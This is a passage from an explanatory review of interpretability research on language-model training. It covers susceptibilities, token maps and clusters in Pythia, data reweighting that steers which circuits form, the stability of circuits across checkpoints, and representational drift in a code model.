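Wang and colleagues checked this on artificial sentences with brackets. Removing head 1:5 sharply raised the loss on the closing bracket. They then replaced the output of the first-layer multigram heads with its average, but only in the input to 1:5, so any damage had to come through that connection. With a quotation nested inside the brackets, the loss rose, starting at the point in training where they expected the change of role. With simple brackets, the effect was small by the end of training. The K-composition scores between multigram heads in the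 two layers also rose together during LM4.

Head 0:7 is a clear case of reorganization. It counts as a multigram head both early and late in training, but the multigrams it handles at step 50,000 differ from those it handled at step 8,500. The change began near the stage boundary at 8,500 steps and continued into LM5, a stage for which the whole-network study had reported no particular change. The refined LLC helped the researchers decide where to look, but the case for the circuit depends on the ablations.

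### Susceptibilities

A refined LLC requires a new sampling run for each kind of text. Susceptibilities use the same samples for every text, so researchers can compute one for each token in a large collection. Each susceptibility measures how one head would respond if token $y$ followed context $x$ slightly more often in the data.

Let $\phi_C(w)$ be the increase in average loss when only the weights of head $C$ move away from the checkpoint. Let $\ell_{xy}$ be the loss on the token $y$ after $x$, and $L$ the average loss over all text. If the pair $xy$ gains a small extra share $h$ of the data, the average loss becomes $L+h(\ell_{xy}-L)$. The sampled weights have a density proportional to $e^{-n\beta L}$ (times the tether), so the change multiplies the probability of each setting by about

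$$1-n\beta h\left(\ell_{xy}(w)-L(w)\right)$$

before renormalization. Settings that are bad for this token become rarer. To first order, the average of $\phi_C$ changes by $-n\beta h$ times the covariance of $\phi_C$ and $\ell_{xy}-L$. Dividing by $n\beta h$ gives the susceptibility:

$$\chi_{xy}^{C}=-\mathrm{Cov}\left[\phi_C,\;\ell_{xy}-L\right]$$

The covariance runs over weights sampled with the original data, so nobody has to retrain the model or even sample again.

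In the earlier example, the token after the second "Durs" is "ley". If changes to an induction head's weights that raise the average loss tend to raise the loss on "ley" even more, the covariance is positive and the susceptibility is negative, which suggests that the head promotes that continuation. A positive susceptibility suggests that the head suppresses it, perhaps by favouring another token.

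### Maps of tokens during training

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, used susceptibilities to draw maps of the same two-layer model at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900. A token in its context has 16 susceptibilities, one per head, which place it in a 16-dimensional space. The researchers did this for 260,000 tokens and reduced the result with UMAP, an algorithm that arranges points in two or three dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours together. They coloured the tokens by pattern, such as word endings, numbers, spacing or induction patterns. (Here a repeated pair counts as an induction pattern only if its second token rarely follows its first.)

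At step 900 the map is a thin strand with the colours mixed. Almost 99% of the variation lies in a single direction, which separates tokens that the heads promote on average from those they suppress. This share is still 95% at the end of training, so all the finer distinctions lie in the remaining 5%.

The second direction of variation separates induction patterns from word endings. In the first layer, the previous-token and current-token heads have the largest weights in this direction, and in the second layer the induction heads differ most from the others. As the induction circuit forms, the plotted strand gets thicker and its colours separate into bands. The second direction accounts for 2.3% of the variation among induction tokens at step 9,000, rising to 6.4% by step 17,500.

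Four maps are too few to show whether this happened suddenly. Wang and colleagues also averaged the susceptibilities of each pattern at many checkpoints. For induction patterns, the averages are small until about step 2,000, then grow slowly, then quickly from sometime before step 10,000. The slow growth begins well inside LM2, which is consistent with the early rise in the K-composition scores.

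The maps also showed an unexpected group of spacing tokens, which had separated from the main body by step 9,000 and formed a fin on its side by the end of training. The tokens in the fin follow runs of other spacing tokens, and the runs get longer towards the outer edge, where some contain hundreds of tokens. Wang and colleagues think the model has developed a way to count spaces, possibly spread over many heads, but they have no explanation of how it works. The order of tokens in the fin shows that the heads' responses vary with the length of the run, but a rough response to long stretches of white space might produce the same fin without any counting.

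### What a projection can show

UMAP mostly preserves which points are close to each other. If tokens of one kind lie together on the map, they probably have similar susceptibilities. The distance between groups, the size of a group and its density are much less reliable, and with unsuitable settings UMAP can produce clusters that are not in the data. Wang and colleagues redrew their maps with neighbourhoods ranging from 15 points to the equivalent of 8,000, and dismissed any feature that did not appear in every map. The printed maps are also flat views of a three-dimensional arrangement, so one group can hide another.

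By this standard, the order of the tokens within the fin is fairly reliable, and a plot of average susceptibility against the number of preceding spaces supports it. The fin's movement, detached from the body at step 9,000 and joined to it again at 17,500, is less certain because it concerns the distance between groups. Models trained from three other random seeds also developed a fin, but the tokens first broke away in a similar manner in only one of them. UMAP shows the fin, but a linear projection onto the three main directions of variation places the same tokens in a dense cluster in the middle.

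A map also cannot establish what role a group of tokens plays in the model's computation. Susceptibilities measure how a head's weights and a token's loss vary together, and several mechanisms could produce the same values. Researchers still have to intervene on a mechanism to confirm it.

### Clusters in Pythia

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of tokens without relying on a map. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model. They then linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours and searched for groups with few links to tokens outside the group, which gave 510 clusters.

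Many clusters reflect what a token does in the text. An asterisk used for multiplication falls into a different cluster from one used for italics, and the opening bracket in "f(x)" falls into a different cluster from the one in "(a)" before a multiple-choice answer. Different words can also share a cluster, as "will", "must", "should" and "would" do when they follow a subject. The researchers checked 30 randomly chosen clusters and found that in most, over 90% of the tokens fitted a single description.

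Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to express a model's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a matching feature, one that was unusually active on the cluster's tokens and not on those of other clusters. This agreement between two very different methods is encouraging, but it is loose. The features came from Pythia-70M, a model five times larger, because none were available for the smaller one. A match also requires only that the feature responds to the same tokens, which could happen even if the two models process them differently. They warn against reading too much into the match rate.

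Results for larger models are mixed. Tokens that cluster together in Pythia-14M also lie close together in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But when Gordon and colleagues clustered the larger models from scratch, they found only 241 to 358 clusters, although one would expect a larger model to make more distinctions. They suggest that sampling is harder and distances are noisier in higher dimensions, and that larger models respond to more patterns at once. According to Levine, a Timaeus report from April 2026, *Spectroscopy at scale*, found tens of thousands of candidate structures in Pythia-1.4B. Gordon and colleagues' clusters come from finished models, so they don't show when the structures formed.

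Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) raise a more basic objection, about the samples, in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They argue that with the usual tether, SGLD moves each weight in a language model by several times its normal size and changes the model's predictions. A tether strong enough to prevent this almost entirely determines the samples, so they hardly reflect the loss. Gordon and colleagues used $\gamma=300$, which on its own would allow a typical displacement of about 0.06 per weight. Their clusters are still too orderly to be noise, but they may describe how the model behaves under fairly large disturbances rather than the geometry close to the trained weights, which is what the theory is about.

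### Changing the data to change the structure

If susceptibilities describe how a network responds to data, one can try to run the calculation backwards. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, arrange the susceptibilities in a matrix $\chi$ with a row for each head and a column for each token. A small reweighting $dh$ of the tokens should then shift the heads' averages by $d\mu=\chi\,dh$ (leaving out constant factors). For a desired shift, the smallest reweighting that achieves it is

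$$dh=\chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu$$

where $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that also exists for matrices that are not square. If the desired shift lies along one of the matrix's main directions, the answer is simply to reweight tokens along the matching direction in the data. For the induction circuit this is the second direction of variation from the token maps.

Wang and Murfet retrained the two-layer language model with different weights on the losses of the tokens that scored most strongly for induction. They trained four models at each weight of 0, 1, 2 and 4. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and had higher prefix-matching scores, and the models with a weight of 4 often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. Removing these tokens from the loss also altered the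 heads' susceptibilities to word parts, word endings and numbers.

The result shows that researchers can control when this circuit forms. It is weaker evidence for the theory, because anyone would expect fewer induction heads in a model that gets no reward for predicting repeated text. The paper does not compare choosing tokens by susceptibility with the obvious alternative, a simple rule that reweights every repeated rare pair. The susceptibility method took about 500 times as much computation as training the model once, so it would have to outperform the simple rule to be worthwhile.

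In another experiment, they edited the text directly. Reducing runs of spaces to single spaces left the model without a coherent spacing fin, and replacing each of half the closing curly brackets with a run of up to 50 produced a new fin for brackets.

### Choosing between two algorithms

The second main experiment tests the theory more directly. Small transformers are trained to decide whether a sequence of parentheses is correctly nested. The training data leave out every sequence that has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but is badly nested, such as "))((". A model can therefore reach perfect training accuracy by checking the nesting (Nested) or by comparing the two totals (Equal-Count). Testing the model on the omitted sequences shows which rule it learned, since Nested gets them all right and Equal-Count gets them all wrong.

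Both solutions have the same training loss, so by the free energy formula a Bayesian learner should favour the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that would raise one solution's LLC more than the other's, and found two recognizable kinds. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. In "almost equal" sequences, the total numbers of opening and closing parentheses differ by two, and the running count of closing parentheses is higher at most points. They replaced part of the training data with extra examples of one kind or the other, and trained 100 new models on each version.

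| Training data | Predicted change in LLC | Measured change in LLC | Mean accuracy on omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| Extra "almost nested" | Up for Nested | Up for Nested, hardly any for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| Extra "almost equal" | Up for Equal-Count | Down for both, most for Nested | 0.497 |

Every model trained with extra "almost nested" sequences learned Equal-Count, as predicted. Impressively, susceptibilities could identify such examples even though both algorithms classify them correctly. With extra "almost equal" sequences, more models learned Nested, also as predicted, but the LLC of Equal-Count fell when it should have risen. The gap between the two solutions still moved in the intended direction.

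Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear approximation. The definition of the susceptibility may also be partly responsible. It measures how the average of the original loss changes as the sampled weights shift, whereas the LLC on new data depends on the new loss, so the susceptibility and the change in the LLC can differ even for tiny changes in the data. For example, in a quadratic direction, an example that makes the loss steeper confines the sampled weights more closely, which makes the susceptibility negative, but the LLC is 1/2 at any steepness.

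### Does degeneracy cause development?

Degeneracy could help determine which structures form, or it could merely change along with them. Estimates of it could also be useful for finding structure whether or not degeneracy plays a causal role. *Patterning* is the best attempt so far to go beyond correlation, because it intervened on the training data and predicted the outcome. But changing the data changes the gradients as well as the LLC of each solution, so either could have changed the outcome.

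For the parentheses, gradient descent may develop whichever check, nesting or totals, is more useful on the examples it receives, which could explain the result without degeneracy. In an "almost equal" sequence, the totals are only slightly off, but closing parentheses outnumber opening ones for much of the sequence, so a model that checks the nesting can easily detect the error. In an "almost nested" sequence, nothing is wrong until the last two tokens, so checking the order adds little to checking the totals.

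Training on the original data produced some models of each kind, which is also hard to reconcile with the Bayesian account. If two solutions have equal loss and their LLCs differ by $\Delta\lambda$, the posterior odds should be about $n^{\Delta\lambda}$ in favour of the one with the lower LLC, ignoring constant terms. With 200,000 training examples, a gap of 1 would mean odds of 200,000 to 1, and odds as even as 2 to 1 would require a gap of only about 0.06. Wang and Murfet state that they assume gradient descent finds the solutions that the posterior favours. In this experiment, random initialization and the order of the data evidently mattered too, though a lower LLC might still have made a solution more likely.

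Evidence from a larger model also suggests that geometry and function change together, but only loosely. Ji and colleagues used interventions to identify a circuit for matching brackets in Pythia-1B, then measured the geometry of all 144 heads and MLP layers at 154 checkpoints. They based this measurement on how much a change in weights alters the model's predictions, rather than its loss. Every checkpoint is then an exact minimum, which avoids the problem of nonzero slopes. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in a component's total curvature had a median rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in how much removing it affected the predictions.

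Most of that correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, so total curvature is a poor guide to which component is changing. A count of tightly constrained directions, which is closer to the LLC than total curvature is, was more specific to individual components. The count followed changes in their causal importance across the model as a whole, but not the growth of a component already in the circuit.

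The third possibility currently has the strongest support. Researchers used refined LLCs to find a circuit, which ablations then confirmed, and used susceptibilities to find training examples that changed which algorithm a model learned. Showing that degeneracy is a cause would require changing the LLC of one solution while keeping the data and the usefulness of each cue the same, for example by giving the network redundant weights that only that solution can use. Redundant weights would complicate the test, because they also change how fast gradient descent learns.

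## The view that a mechanism outlasts the parts that carry it

A finding about a network can describe an algorithm or name the components that carry it out. "The model finds the last place where the current token occurred and copies what came next" describes an algorithm, a series of steps that turns the text into a prediction. "Heads 1:6 and 1:7 do this" names components. If other heads take over the job, the second statement becomes false but the first may remain true. So even if heads often change roles, as the multigram heads did, findings might remain true throughout training if they describe the algorithm.

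A good reason to expect a mechanism to outlast its parts is that training rewards a model for its predictions, whichever heads produce them. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained small GPT-style models repeatedly from different random starting weights and looked for each head's closest match in the other copies. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity of these matches was 1.0 in layer 1 but only about 0.7 in layer 5. The residual stream was comparatively stable. Which head performs a given function therefore depends partly on the random starting weights, and it might also change within a single run.

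### Four tasks in Pythia

The best-known evidence for the view is from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at 154 checkpoints covering 300 billion tokens of training. They used four tasks:

- Indirect object identification: after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should prefer "Mary" to "John".
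- Gendered pronouns: after a sentence about Paul that ends in "isn't", it should prefer "he" to "she".
- Greater-than: if a war began in 1732 and ended in "17…", the next two digits should be above 32.
- Subject-verb agreement: after "The keys on the cabinet", it should prefer "are" to "is".

To find a circuit, the team scored each connection by estimating how much the model's performance would change if that connection's signal came from a corrupted prompt, such as one with the two names swapped. They then kept the smallest set of top-scoring connections that preserved at least 80% of the performance.

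Once a model had learned a task, its performance hardly declined, but the components that carried out the task kept changing. In Pythia-160M, head 4:6 began to copy the correct name after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. The main "successor" head, 5:9, which raises the probability of "12" after "11", lost this behaviour towards the end of training, while head 11:0 acquired more of it. Larger models had steadier circuits, though the gendered-pronoun circuit could still change considerably late in training. Circuit size sometimes stayed level and sometimes fluctuated, with no clear pattern.

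Some of this turnover may come from the method. If two heads contribute almost equally and the search needs only one of them to reach 80%, a tiny change in their scores can change which one it selects. That explanation doesn't apply to heads 4:6 and 5:9, because the team directly measured what those heads did.

### How they decided that the algorithm was the same

Tigges and colleagues followed the algorithm itself for only one of the four tasks, indirect object identification. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already worked out how GPT-2 does it, and Pythia's version has the same three steps:

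1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already occurred.
2. S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) pass on which name it was and where it stood. This steers the next heads away from it.
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it. Copy-suppression heads lower the probability of the repeated name.

For each step, the team computed the share of the total effect that came from heads of the expected types. They replaced a head's output with its output on an altered prompt, let the change pass only through a chosen group of later heads, and measured how much the model's preference for "Mary" shifted. For the second step, for example, the share is the effect of the S-inhibition heads on the name movers divided by the effect of all earlier heads on the name movers. If a new kind of head began doing part of a step's work, that step's share would fall.

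The scores stayed roughly level in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, even when individual heads swapped roles. They were above 70% for the last step and generally above 50% for the others. This is evidence of continuity because the team reclassified the heads at each checkpoint, and the scores could have dropped.

The test is also fairly coarse. The first step counts any head with an above-average induction or duplicate-token score. Unlike an induction head, a duplicate-token head attends to the earlier "John" itself, so a model could replace one mechanism with the other and keep the same score on this step. The circuit in Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads, but the circuits in the larger models do. The team counts this as a small difference within the same algorithm. With scores not far above 50%, almost half of the effect at a step could also come from heads that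 the description leaves out.

The team also applied the test only to checkpoints that already had every type of head, so the test cannot detect an earlier algorithm, such as whatever makes models briefly favour the wrong name early in training.

### Agreement, neuron by neuron

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, October 2026) studied subject-verb agreement by tracking individual neurons as well as attention heads in Pythia-1B and in ten training runs of Pythia-410M that differ only in their random seed. Its main test sentences have a second noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors", where the verb must agree with "guard". A model gets credit only if it chooses the correct verb form for both the singular and the plural version of the subject.

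| Model | Accuracy at step 2,000 | Accuracy at step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 99.0% | 94.8% |
| Pythia-410M (median of ten runs) | 96.9% | 91.7% |

At step 512 every model was below 2%, because all of them favored singular verbs regardless of the subject. Subject-verb agreement therefore appears within the first 2% of training. The slight decline afterwards comes from sentences whose second noun differs in number from the subject.

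To measure how much a set of components matters, Yao and colleagues start from the agreement gap $G$, the logarithm of how many times more probable the correct verb is than the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. They then intervene in two ways. To test necessity, they replace the components' activations with their averages, which removes the information about this particular subject. To test sufficiency, they replace them with the activations from the same sentence with the subject's number changed, and see whether the model's choice of verb changes too:

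$$\text{necessity}=\frac{G-G_{\text{average}}}{G}\qquad\qquad\text{sufficiency}=\frac{G-G_{\text{swap}}}{G-G_{\text{other}}}$$

$G_{\text{other}}$ is the gap when the model is given the other sentence. It is computed with the same two verbs in the same order, so it is normally negative. In the finished Pythia-1B, $G$ is 3.48 and $G_{\text{other}}$ is −3.48. For the circuit described below, averaging leaves a gap of 0.76 (78% necessary) and swapping gives −2.29 (83% sufficient).

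The size of the circuit is a number called $k_{50}$. The team ranked all MLP neurons at the subject's position by their estimated contribution to the gap. They then looked for the smallest number of top-ranked neurons that is at least 50% necessary and at least 50% sufficient. (They tested only powers of two and interpolated between them, so the counts are approximate.) They scored heads in the same way, taking the lower of the two percentages. In Pythia-1B, three heads matter most:

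| Step | $k_{50}$ | Neurons shared with the row above | Head 15:7 | Head 15:2 | Head 13:7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | – | 49.4% | 30.7% | under 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 70 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 40 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 21 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 20 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 29 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

At step 2,000, heads 15:7 and 15:2 carry the subject's number to the end of the phrase. By step 18,000, head 13:7 has become the most important, and 15:7 ends up with almost no role. Many of the neurons stay in use, and those that had acted through 15:7 come to act through 13:7.

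The runs of Pythia-410M mostly followed the same pattern. In the eight runs without serious training problems, $k_{50}$ fell from 345–766 at step 2,000 to 6–58 at the end. The leading head changed in six of the ten runs, and the three most important heads at the end were never the same three as at step 2,000. The new leading head was in an earlier layer in three runs and a later one in two, so the changes had no consistent direction.

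### What "most neurons stay" means

The neurons seem to be the steadier part of the circuit. Yao and colleagues found that, in the median run of Pythia-410M, the neurons that belonged to the $k_{50}$ set at every checkpoint they examined after step 8,000 made up 85% of the smallest set in that run. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026), however, reports that the set of neurons carrying a behaviour never stabilises in a model of computer code.

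The 85% figure describes a small core after the circuit has already shrunk. Between steps 2,000 and 5,000, 485 of the 555 neurons in Pythia-1B's set dropped out. A list of the agreement neurons made at step 2,000 would have included most of those that mattered later, but most of the neurons on it would have dropped out by step 5,000. The circuit therefore seems much more stable when traced backwards from the end of training, as most interpretability researchers do, than when followed forwards from step 2,000.

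A neuron can drop out of the set while still contributing, because the set also shrinks when a few neurons become strong enough to pass the 50% mark without the others. The trend also depends on the threshold. At 70%, the count for Pythia-1B rises again at the final checkpoint. Yao and colleagues suggest this is because the model has come to rely more on neurons at the end of the phrase, which $k_{50}$ does not count.

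Training loss spiked in two of the Pythia-410M runs, at around steps 83,000 and 123,000, and $k_{50}$ rose sharply at the same time in both. In the run with the earlier spike, the model remained good at agreement, although none of the 12 neurons in the set at step 50,000 was in the final set. In the other run, the model lost much of its ability to handle agreement and had to relearn it, and only one of 35 neurons remained in the set. The first run is an extreme example of an ability outlasting its components. The team did not reconstruct the algorithm before and after the spike, so it is unknown whether the algorithm also survived.

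### The final circuit

In the fully trained Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues reduced the circuit to 18 neurons and head 13:7. Ten neurons at the subject's position respond strongly to plural nouns and weakly to singular ones. The head moves this information to the end of the phrase, using one dimension of its 256-dimensional output. Eight neurons in the last two layers then act on it. Three of them push the output towards the correct verb and the other five push it away, so removing those five increases the agreement gap by about 25%.

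This circuit performs almost as well as the full set of neurons in the relevant layers and positions, which is about 6,000 times as large and scores 83% for necessity and 88% for sufficiency. It also works for sentences with relative clauses and for 80 examples from Wikipedia. Its sufficiency falls to 42% when an adverb comes just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often".

The team assembled the circuit partly by hand and does not present it as the whole mechanism. The circuit leaves out head 15:2, the neurons at the preposition and the first MLP layer, which may be where the model computes whether the subject is singular or plural. More importantly for this view, the team built the circuit only for the last checkpoint. They showed that components were replaced, but did not compare a full early algorithm with a full late one.

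### Semantic roles

In a third study, *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) studied semantic roles, the parts that people and things play in an event, which are more abstract than grammar. For example, "The courier delivered the package to the" calls for a destination such as "office", while "The courier delivered the package with the" calls for an instrument such as "truck". At each checkpoint, they kept the 200 connections that contributed most to predicting the right kind of word.

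In Pythia-1B, the set of components stabilized by step 128 for instruments and locations, by step 5,000 for times and by step 50,000 for beneficiaries (the people for whom something is done). A set counts as stable if its overlap between neighbouring checkpoints is at least 0.6, measured as the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either set. This threshold is loose, since two sets of equal size can reach it with a quarter of their members different.

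The circuits' performance varied more than their components did. When only the beneficiary circuit was active, the share of the model's accuracy that remained jumped at step 50,000, then fell sharply and partly recovered. Aljaafari and colleagues interpret such swings as periods when the model has a circuit but makes little use of it. The swings could instead arise because the limit of 200 connections sometimes leaves out important ones. In either case, a researcher who checked only whether the components were still present would have missed the change.

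The paper's abstract also reports that larger models reuse similar components but connect them differently. Between pairs of models, the overlap is 24–51% for components and 11–17% for connections. This could suggest which findings last, but the comparison is between finished models of different sizes and families, not checkpoints of one model.

Connections would overlap less than components even without any rewiring, because two connections match only if both ends do. The 42% overlap between Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B means that they share about 59% of the components in their top 30. If the ends matched independently, about 35% of the connections would match at both ends, giving an overlap of 21%. The reported figure is 17%, so this effect would account for most of the gap. The same calculation gives 30% for Pythia-1B and LLaMA-1B, but the reported overlap is only 14%, so the case for different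 wiring is stronger for that pair.

Even the overlap in components is hard to interpret. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) points out that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason for head 5 of one model to do the same job as head 5 of another. If the comparison matched heads by number, many of the shared components may be MLPs, which avoid this problem because each layer has only one.

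### How coarse the description is

Trott distinguishes five ways in which two circuits can be the same. Their parts can do the same job, develop at the same point in training, sit in the same place, interact with other parts in the same way, or occupy similar regions of weight space. Circuits can be the same in some of these ways but not others. Across four small Pythia models with nine runs each, previous-token heads emerged very consistently at around step 1,000, but their positions varied considerably.

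By the first criterion, Pythia-1B's agreement circuit stayed the same, because head 13:7 does the job that 15:7 used to do. The third gives the opposite answer. For the fourth, it depends on how much detail the description includes:

| Description of agreement in Pythia-1B | Step 2,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The model registers the subject's number, moves it to the end of the phrase and uses it to choose the verb | True | True |
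| One or two heads in the last four layers do most of the moving | True | True |
| The moving heads read the number only at the subject's position | True | False |
| Head 15:7 does most of the moving | True | False |

The third row is the most interesting because it concerns the flow of information rather than which head is involved. The early heads read almost nothing at the preposition, but at the end of training head 13:7 gets a signal there about half as strong as the one from the subject. By then, some of the information about number evidently reaches the preposition before the head moves it on.

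The last step seems to have changed as well. Heads 15:7 and 15:2 are in the last layer, so no later layer can act on their output. Head 13:7 is followed by two layers, which contain the eight neurons in the final circuit. At step 2,000, the highest-scoring neuron at the end of the phrase had about a fifth of the estimated contribution of the highest-scoring neuron at the subject. By the end of training, it had 1.7 times as much. One could call this the same algorithm with an extra stage of processing, or a new algorithm that produces the same output.

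A coarser description makes a finding last longer but less informative. The first row of the table is close to a restatement of the task, because any model that makes verbs agree with distant subjects must register the subject's number, move it and use it. That description would almost certainly remain true as long as the model's behaviour stayed the same, so its remaining true is weak evidence that the mechanism survived.

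The three-step account of indirect object identification describes a specific algorithm that the task may not require. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2026) trained a model with one layer and two heads to solve a symbolic version of the task perfectly. Heads in a single layer cannot pass results to one another, so that model cannot be using three successive groups of heads. The symbolic task is simpler than the one with English sentences, but the result suggests that Pythia could have used another algorithm. This makes the stability that Tigges and colleagues found more impressive. They warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms and may not show the same stability. All of their models came from one family, with the same architecture and training setup.

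### What would count against the view

A model would be a counterexample to this view if it kept an ability while the steps behind it changed, so that interventions no longer had the effects that the old description had correctly predicted. In the test for indirect object identification, the scores would fall as heads of unknown types took over, while the model kept choosing the correct name. Another replaced head or a smaller circuit would not be a counterexample, since the view allows for both.

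Training can replace one algorithm with another in small models, as when the regression transformers of Carroll and colleagues moved from a general method to a specialized one. Yao and colleagues compare the shrinking of their circuit to grokking, in which a general solution replaces memorization. If the parallel is exact, the early algorithm for agreement in Pythia was also replaced, so it did not outlast its components.

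Someone could test this view by building the agreement circuit at step 2,000 from sentences with prepositional phrases alone, then trying it on sentences with relative clauses. The final circuit passes this test, with necessity and sufficiency between 76% and 89%. If the early circuit also passed, that would support the view that the model kept one algorithm and changed its components. If it failed while the model still chose the right verbs, that would mean the model first used separate mechanisms for different kinds of sentence and later replaced them with a shared one.

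## The view that internal change is continuous

In Pythia, the heads that handle subject-verb agreement kept changing long after the model had learned agreement. If most concepts are like this, the components that represent them change before, during and after every stage boundary, so no boundary is special. The best evidence for this view comes from a model trained on computer code, and the main idea comes from neuroscience.

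### Drift in the brain

Representational drift is a gradual change in the set of neurons that carry a representation while behaviour stays the same. Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, followed neurons in mice that had already learned to run a virtual T-shaped maze. Many of these neurons fired at a particular place in the maze. Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, reanalysed the recordings. Of the neurons with a strong preference for one place, 60% changed that preference within two weeks and 80% within 30 days. On any day, the preferred places of some set of neurons covered the whole maze, but the neurons in that set kept changing.

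Rule and colleagues also fitted linear decoders, which estimate a mouse's position from a weighted sum of neural activity. A decoder fitted on one day did worse the further away the test day was, so the drift affected information that a fixed decoder would need. But a single decoder fitted to several days at once did better than it could have if the drift were purely random, and changing the decoder's weights by roughly 12–25% per session was enough to keep up with the drift.

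Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, recorded over 110,000 neurons in six mice across 47 days. The correlation between two sessions' activity patterns at the same place fell from 0.47 for neighbouring sessions to 0.12 for the most distant ones. The change resembled a rotation of the whole pattern, which alters what each neuron does but preserves the relations between the patterns for different places. The correlation fell only slightly more slowly after statistically controlling for the animals' movements.

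Some apparent drift in animals comes from changes in how they look at a stimulus, according to *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*. Researchers can avoid this problem with a language model by giving every checkpoint the same text.

### Following 169 pieces of Python

In *Representational drift in a code model* (November 2026), Piotr Wilam looked for drift in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code with 147,456 MLP neurons. Wilam compared 35 checkpoints between 4.19 billion and 2.03 trillion tokens of training, a period in which the learning rate was constant. At each checkpoint, Wilam measured which neurons responded to each of 169 Python constructs, such as the `for` loop or the built-in function `len`.

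A companion paper, Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, sets out the method. For the `for` loop it works like this:

1. Generate 720 prompts that contain a `for` loop, and another 720 in which the word "for" has some other role, for example in a comment. Names, nesting and surrounding code vary at the rates found in public Python files.
2. Record every neuron's activation at the word "for", in units of that neuron's normal variation at similar positions in ordinary code.
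3. Subtract the neuron's average over the second group from its average over the first. What remains is its response to the loop, as opposed to the word.
4. Take the 5% of neurons with the largest values. These 7,373 neurons are the carrier set.
5. Repeat everything with a second battery of prompts generated from the same rates.

The two batteries give carrier sets that overlap by about 84% at the same checkpoint, compared with 5% for two random sets. So about 16% of the set can differ without any change in the model, and Wilam subtracts this noise from the turnover between checkpoints.

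Wilam predicted in writing, before looking at the data, that the carrier sets of most constructs would stop changing at some point in the two trillion tokens.

### Three timescales

For 16 of the constructs, the grammar largely determines what comes next at certain positions, such as the colon after `for x in y`. Wilam tracked the loss at 24 such kinds of position. Between 4.19 and 84 billion tokens, the loss fell at 15 of them. Over the remaining 96% of training, it fell at none, stayed flat at 20 and rose at four. (Under the strictest definition of "flat", 14 count as rising.) This is a narrow test of behaviour, because the model's loss on its whole corpus kept falling.

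Wilam then set the output of the carriers to zero and compared the rise in loss at such positions with the effect of removing random sets of the same size:

| | 4.19 billion tokens | 84 billion | 2.03 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra loss from removing the current carriers (median, nats) | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 95% interval | 0.02 to 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.66 | 0.10 to 0.70 |
| Constructs whose carriers mattered more than every one of 320 random sets | 2 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

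The model clearly came to rely more on the carriers during the first 84 billion tokens. The evidence that this reliance kept growing afterward is weaker, because the last two intervals overlap widely and the count in the bottom row does not change.

Meanwhile, the carrier neurons kept changing. Between checkpoints 20,000 to 30,000 steps apart, turnover beyond the noise was 40% of the set at 84 billion tokens and still 30% near the end of training. None of the 169 carrier sets settled. Choosing the top 1% or 2% of neurons instead of the top 5% gave the same result, and the full profile of responses, with no cutoff, also kept changing.

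### Could a settling have gone unnoticed?

Under Wilam's rule, a construct has settled once the share of its carriers kept until a later checkpoint crosses a threshold and stays above it. A failure to find settling means little unless the rule can detect it, so Wilam tested the rule by inserting artificial settlings, some abrupt and some gradual, into the measured turnover curves at five points in training.

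| Artificial settling | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Abrupt, at any date from 84 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens | 99.1–99.4% |
| Gradual, at dates up to 500 billion tokens | 99.4–100% |
| Gradual, at 1 or 1.5 trillion tokens | 0% |
| None inserted | 0% (no false detections in 338 trials) |

A gradual settling late in training would therefore have gone unnoticed. This is a serious gap, because change slowed throughout the record and one might expect it to slowly come to a stop. Early on, 54% of a carrier set was replaced over 1,000 steps, beyond what noise would explain, and by 84 billion tokens this had fallen to 19%.

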